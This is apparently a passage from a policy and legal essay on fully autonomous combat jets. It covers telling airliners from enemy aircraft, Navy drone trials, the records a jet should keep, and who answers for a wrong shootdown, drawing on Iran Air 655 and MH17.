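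**Amid civil traffic**, the main safeguard is current information. The San Remo Manual advises states to set up procedures that keep commanders aware "on a continuous basis" of civil routes and flight plans. Iran Air Flight 655 shows why a list of routes is not enough. Trsek notes that it was inside a civil air corridor, but it was late, more than three miles from the centreline, and had left an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. Software that compared the flight with the timetable would have found a mismatch, whereas a person who could phone air traffic control might have learned in a few seconds that it was late.

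A state could keep some autonomy here by letting the jet fire on its own only at missiles aimed at it. That would restore the defensive purpose and the distinctive target, two of the conditions that made automatic ship defence acceptable. The state would still need to take care, because debris or a shot at a misidentified track can kill people in a crowded sky.

**In a town**, almost none of the conditions hold. Trsek accepts that supporting troops close to the enemy may be too difficult for autonomous aircraft. According to a 2002 RAND study he cites, automatic classification in cities was unlikely to be reliable enough for automatic attacks. He sees a partial solution in a system then in use in the Middle East, which showed pilots the nearest friendly units that carried trackers. Software could keep an autonomous aircraft's fire away from those positions. However, civilians carry no trackers,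 so the system protects only the attacker's own side.

Predictability fails first in a town because no test range resembles it closely enough. The streets differ, people move between cover and the open, and the same lorry may carry ammunition in the morning and a family in the afternoon. Better software may eventually recognise more of this, but the commander would still be relying on tests from other towns, and almost every shot would need a new judgement of proportionality.

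### The Navy's target drones

One American trial resembled the patrol mission. On 11 December 2025, the US Navy flew two BQM-177As, small jet drones normally used as practice targets, over the Point Mugu Sea Range off California. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software flew the drones. A computer network linked them to a virtual F/A-18, acting as mission lead, and to two simulated enemy aircraft. The F/A-18 directed the drones to defend assigned patrol stations. When the simulated enemies tried to enter those areas, the drones responded "according to their mission tasking".

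A Navy project lead called this the first time her team had flown "a fully autonomous aircraft in execution of a mission" beyond the remote operator's sight. She seems to use "fully autonomous" to mean that nobody steered the aircraft. The Navy did not report whether the drones chose which enemy to engage, or whether anyone approved a simulated shot.

The trial is useful evidence that software can keep two real jets at their assigned stations and react to moving intruders. It followed an August demonstration of the basic flight behaviour, and the whole effort took 16 months. Engineers also made progress with the Navy's version of the A-GRA interface.

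The trial provides hardly any evidence on identification. A computer generated both enemies, so their identities and positions were known exactly, and the drones' own sensors had no real aircraft to find or misidentify. The Navy reported no civil traffic in the scenario, no jamming and no weapon release. A sea range suits such work because its controllers can keep other traffic away, but this removes the problem that makes a real patrol hard, which is telling enemies from other traffic. The trial was also far too short to reveal rare failures.

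Later trials have left much the same gaps. Ceder (2026), in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, reports that in September 2026 Navy staff at the same range wrote a plan of what an MQ-20 should do and when, sent it to the aircraft and watched the aircraft carry it out. This tests whether an aircraft follows a limited order. The Air Force's first CCA missile shot was at a digital target in what DVIDS calls "secluded airspace".

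The Navy could cheaply close part of the gap by using the network that supplied two simulated enemies to replay a day of recorded airline traffic, with an unannounced rescue helicopter and an airliner whose transponder fails halfway across the airspace. Testing the sensors would still require real aircraft.

### When the environment changes during a flight

An area that suits an autonomous aircraft at take-off may not suit it an hour later. Airspace over eastern Ukraine changed within days in July 2014. After a military transport was shot down there on 14 July, Ukraine closed the airspace below 32,000 feet (about 9,750 metres). Airliners kept crossing above that height, roughly 160 of them on 17 July alone, so the closure was not evidence that the area was free of them. That day a Buk missile hit Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 at 33,000 feet, about 300 metres above the closed airspace, and killed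 all 298 people aboard. The missile's crew probably mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military aircraft.

A patrol area can change much faster. If a missile hits a ship inside the zone, rescue helicopters may arrive within the hour, flying low and without a flight plan. A thunderstorm can push airliners off their routes. A neighbouring country may enter or leave the war. The enemy can also change the environment on purpose, for example by sending bombers along an airway.

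The jet's own position also matters, because the San Remo Manual bars a warring state's military aircraft from neutral airspace. If one enters, the neutral state must use the means it has to make the aircraft land, and may attack it if it ignores the order. A jet that drifts into neutral airspace without a radio link cannot receive the order, so even an innocent navigation error may lead a neutral air force to fire on it and leave its software to determine whether to fire back.

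How far around the box a commander has to watch depends on how long the jet may act on old information. An airliner at 900 km an hour covers a distance *d* of 15 km for every minute since the last update. If nothing is known about its plans, it could have come from anywhere within that distance of the box:

area to watch = area of the box + perimeter × *d* + π*d*²

| Time since the last update | Distance *d* | Area to watch, for a square box of 5,000 square km |
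|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 30 km | About 16,000 square km |
| 10 minutes | 150 km | About 118,000 square km |
| 2 hours | 1,800 km | About 10.7 million square km |

The last area is larger than Canada. Flight plans make the task much easier in practice, since most airliners follow them, but they do not cover diversions, emergencies or military flights. A radar aircraft can monitor about 100,000 square km and warn the jet in time. But if the jet spends two hours out of contact, no affordable amount of surveillance before take-off can establish that the box will stay empty.

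This gives the renewal messages a second use, provided the controller has to confirm at short intervals that the surrounding airspace is still clear. Each renewal then also records a person's judgement that the environment still suits the aircraft, whereas messages sent automatically every minute by a computer at the controller's station show only that the radio works. The jet would lose its authority if the link failed, or if an airliner turned towards the box and the controller stopped renewing. However, the controller may already have several aircraft to supervise, and confirming each renewal would demand more of their attention.

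## Recording what the aircraft did and who answers for it

If a fully autonomous jet shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators will want to know who last confirmed that the airspace was clear and what that person could see. They cannot ask a pilot what the jet detected or why it fired, so they depend on its records. The last of the seven tests is whether an independent investigator could reconstruct the attack from those records.

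### What the tapes from USS Vincennes showed

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. Seven minutes later they mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. In a report later that day, the ship's officers said the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet, flying at 445 knots and transmitting a military transponder code.

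The ship's data tapes contradicted all these details. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the airliner climbed steadily to 13,500 feet, flew at about 380 knots and sent only a civil code.

A courier took the tapes off the ship two days after the shooting. A naval laboratory in Virginia signed for the tapes and copied them before its engineers began work. The engineers could then follow the airliner second by second and see which buttons most of the operators had pressed.

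Several sailors remembered the aircraft descending. The one who reported this most insistently had a console that would have shown it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that he was so sure a fighter was attacking that his mind rejected conflicting readings. The captain's air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on his own console but passed the report on without looking.

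The tapes left some questions open. The military code had appeared briefly on a separate device whose readings did not always reach the main system. The device's operator may have left it pointed at the airfield and picked up a military aircraft on the ground, but investigators found this plausible without being able to confirm it. They also could not recover the console actions of the captain and his two senior officers, and Iran did not supply the airliner's flight recorder.

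### Who was to blame, and who investigated

Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct. He thought the captain, Will Rogers, had acted prudently on what his crew told him, although Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been decisive and censured the air-defence adviser. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, and the defence secretary withdrew the censure on his advice. All of them had the same tapes, so they disagreed about how much the errors mattered and what to expect of people under that pressure.

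After the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that they blamed the operators, not the Aegis system. The radar was not at fault, but the large screens in front of the captain could not show live altitude. Crowe recommended that the screens show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

Critics thought the inquiry too lenient. Trsek cites officers from other ships who accused Rogers of aggression, breaking the rules of engagement and entering Iranian waters. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters when it fired, although the crew had told the aircraft in radio warnings that the ship was in international waters. Trsek also applies the medical explanation to Rogers, but the investigators applied it to the sailor who reported the descent.

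Crowe's first public account had been wrong about the airliner's speed, altitude and route, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. John Buche, a State Department official at the time, recalls in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) that the government was "in full damage-control mode". Fogarty also came from the staff of Central Command, whose task force commander had agreed to the shot. The Navy nevertheless had to correct its story because of the tapes, and this is the best argument for recording data that nobody involved can easily change.

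### What the jet should record

| Record | What to store | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The signed order, its author, the test results the author received, and the limits loaded into the jet | Whether the jet carried the order the commander gave |
| Software version | The exact version of every program, image library and setting | Whether anyone had tested this combination |
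| Sensor data | Raw radar, infrared and transponder signals, position, and the sensors' self-tests | Whether the sensors worked |
| Identification result | The score for every possible type of aircraft, the evidence used, and the threshold | Why the software classified the contact as hostile |
| Orders received | Every message, including rejected ones, and every gap in the link | Whether anyone tried to stop the attack, or could have |
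| Monitor interventions | Each check of a limit and each override | Whether the shot was within the limits |
| Weapon release | The time, the chosen track, and the data passed to the missile | What the missile was aimed at |

All entries need times from one clock. Otherwise an investigator may not be able to tell whether a "hold" order arrived two seconds before the launch or two seconds after.

Raw sensor data matter more on an autonomous jet than they did on the Vincennes. In 1988 the crew got the altitude wrong even though the ship's computers had it right. On the jet, the software itself may misinterpret the sensor data, and a log that stored only "hostile fighter" would repeat the mistake. The recorder should therefore take its data directly from the sensors, before the mission software processes them.

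A crash-proof memory may be too small to hold all the raw sensor data from a flight. If the sensors produced 200 megabytes a second (an invented figure), a two-hour patrol would generate 1.44 terabytes, and a 100-gigabyte memory would hold just over eight minutes of it. Designers could instead keep a compact log of the whole flight, plus the raw data from the minutes around each identification. Devitt suggests that a logbook could compress uneventful periods and highlight changes or ambiguity. That would make the log easier to read, but the software might not highlight its own errors, so investigators would still need the full version.

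### Keeping the records safe and honest

An airliner's recorder can survive a violent crash, an hour of intense fire and weeks in deep water. Investigators recovered the data from Air France Flight 447's recorders in 2011, after almost two years about 3,900 metres down in the Atlantic. Some F/A-18s carry a recorder that ejects and floats, which would suit a jet that patrols over the sea. A charge that destroys the jet to protect its secrets must not destroy the recorder.

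If the jet crashes, an enemy may reach the wreck before the jet's own side does. To keep the log secret, the jet can encrypt each entry with a public key, while the private key needed to read it stays at home. Planners can also store copies of the order and the software on the ground before take-off, so that investigators don't need the wreck to recover them. The jet can transmit a short summary whenever it has a link, but it can't do so under jamming or radio silence, which may leave a gap in the transmitted record during the attack.

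State officials may also have a reason to alter a record. To make this detectable, the recorder can compute a short digital fingerprint from each entry and the fingerprint before it. Changing one entry then changes every later fingerprint. If an outside body holds the last fingerprint, nobody can rewrite the log unnoticed. This method does not reveal an entry that was false from the start, and a government can still refuse to release the log.

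The squadron needs a copy of the recording quickly, because other jets may have the same fault. A second, sealed copy should go to an investigator outside the chain of command that ordered the flight. A state will rarely give raw sensor data to a foreign government, so it may need investigators with security clearance who can publish conclusions without revealing how the radar works. The copies also have to be kept for years, since the claims over Flight 655 took more than seven years to settle.

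### The state answers for its forces

Article 91 of the 1977 Protocol makes a warring state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The fourth Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, has the same rule. Ford, a US Army lawyer, applies the general principles of state responsibility to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*. A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and it then owes full reparation. This holds even if its agents exceeded their authority or disobeyed instructions.

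Ford suggests treating the weapon as an entity that the state has empowered to act on its behalf. A simpler argument is that the jet's actions are attributable to the state because the officers who launched it belong to the armed forces, which are part of the state. This holds even if the jet's software chooses the target.

A state's responsibility does not generally depend on intent, but it does require a breach of a legal obligation. The duty to take precautions requires only what is feasible, so if the state's forces did everything feasible and the jet still hit an airliner, the state could argue that it had broken no rule on attacks.

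Even a strong claim may never reach judgment. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the United States objected to the court's jurisdiction. The two governments settled in February 1996. Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million, which also covered cases before another tribunal. Of this, $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The United States expressed deep regret, and the two governments agreed that the settlement would set no legal precedent.

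The payment was *ex gratia*, meaning the United States did not accept a legal duty to make it (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*, 2016). The families received money, but no international court ruled on whether the shooting was lawful.

### Trsek's claim, and the missing intent

Trsek considers it absurd to hold fighter pilots liable for misidentifying aircraft that they could not see and knew only from electronic data. The same reasoning applies to an autonomous jet. He therefore regards responsibility as "displaced" to whoever sets the threshold for firing. A commander who accepts a lower threshold so that the jet will fire more often answers for the extra risk.

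This is a sound rule for running an air force, and signed records would make it workable. It is much less certain that a criminal court could convict the person the rule identifies. A commander who sets the threshold at 95 per cent accepts that up to one shot in 20 may be wrong, but he does not intend to hit an airliner and does not know that one is there.

Ford describes the main obstacles to prosecution. A war crime generally requires intent, knowledge, or at least gross carelessness that blatantly departs from accepted standards. Ordinary negligence is not enough. The prosecutor also has to show that the accused caused the deaths. That is easy if an operator activates a missile and it destroys an obviously civilian aircraft ten seconds later, but harder if someone activates a weapon in January and it selects an airliner in April. A two-hour patrol is much closer to the first case, especially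 if the order fixed the area and the targets.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of failing to control others. He must have had effective control over subordinates who committed crimes, known or had reason to know of those crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits an autonomous jet badly, because software cannot commit a crime and nobody can punish it. Ford adds that an international tribunal has held that knowing of just any risk, however low, is not enough.

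This leaves some commanders open to prosecution. Suppose a commander has read in a test report that the software often mistakes airliners for bombers in haze, and he sends the jet into haze over an air route anyway. A prosecutor could charge him directly with gross carelessness, without treating the jet as his subordinate. The record of which test results he received would be central evidence. A commander might therefore avoid reading the results, so the mission-loading software should require him to sign the warnings.

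Critics of autonomous weapons can fairly object that often nobody would have the guilty mind that criminal law requires. The state still owes reparation for a breach, because its responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty individual. But reparation meets the claim of victims' families for compensation better than their claim for justice, since a payment from the treasury may not deter the next officer who sets a threshold too low.

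Having a pilot aboard does not guarantee a conviction either. Trsek reports that after the two F-15 pilots shot down the Black Hawks in 1994, the lead pilot received immunity in return for his testimony, and the other faced 26 charges of negligent homicide. Neither received more than administrative penalties.

### Designers and testers

Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, assigns responsibility to four "layers of control": the politicians who decide to use the weapons in a war, the officials who review and approve them, the developers who decide how they recognise targets, and the forces that use them. This suits an autonomous jet better than looking for one culprit, because an attack may combine a developer's untested assumption, a premature approval and a careless order. Hughes thinks existing law is mostly sufficient, but proposes a modest addition to cover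 those who review weapons.

It would be hard to convict a developer of a war crime. Ford cites two scholars who found no international case in which a court had convicted anyone of a war crime for acts before the war began. Engineers who update the software during the war could not argue that their acts came before it, but a prosecutor would still need to prove what they knew or intended.

Civil claims may fail too. Families of Flight 655's victims sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both, because American law bars such suits over combat. A manufacturer at fault might therefore lose a contract without paying the victims.

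### One wrong shot, four explanations

Suppose the jet on the two-hour patrol shoots down a chartered cargo aircraft. The jet was inside its authorised area and hours, it had fired only one missile, and its software reported 96 per cent confidence against a threshold of 95. The monitor had received no civil transponder signal from the target. Because the jet acted within its authorisation, investigators have to establish why those limits did not prevent the shootdown.

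| Explanation | Records that point to it | Who may be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bad order | The staff had a notice of diverted flights before take-off, or the threshold was below the minimum in the rules of engagement | The commander and his staff |
| Sensor fault | Air traffic control recorded the aircraft's transponder, but the jet's receiver recorded nothing and had failed a self-test | Maintenance crews, the manufacturer, or whoever cleared the jet to fly |
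| Software fault | The raw data contain the civil code, but the software attached it to another contact | Developers, testers, and the officials who approved that version |
| Unavoidable error | The transponder had failed, the jet worked as tested, and nobody had information that would have prevented the shot | Possibly nobody |

The investigators would compare the signed order with the limits loaded into the jet and with what the staff knew when they wrote the order. Air traffic control's recordings would give them an independent record of the cargo aircraft, as the tapes did for Flight 655. If that record differed from the jet's, the raw sensor data would show where the difference began. Without those data, the investigators could not tell whether the receiver failed to pick up a signal or the software ignored it.

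Investigators could also replay the raw data through the same software in a laboratory. If the software makes the same mistake every time, engineers can look for the cause. If it errs in only one run out of 50, the fault may depend on timing, so the recorder also has to store the order in which the computers processed the signals.

More than one explanation may be true. A receiver may have failed on a jet that a planner should have grounded. Aboard the Vincennes, similarly, the false report combined with a screen that did not show the altitude.

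The last explanation deserves the most suspicion because everyone involved would prefer it. It also becomes less convincing each time it is used. On the earlier figures, a fleet of 500 jets would wrongly attack a protected aircraft about every ten days. A commander might honestly call the first loss unavoidable. By the third in a month, the fleet's records would have shown the government and its commanders what to expect, and anyone who ordered the next patrol without changing anything would find it much harder to claim ignorance.
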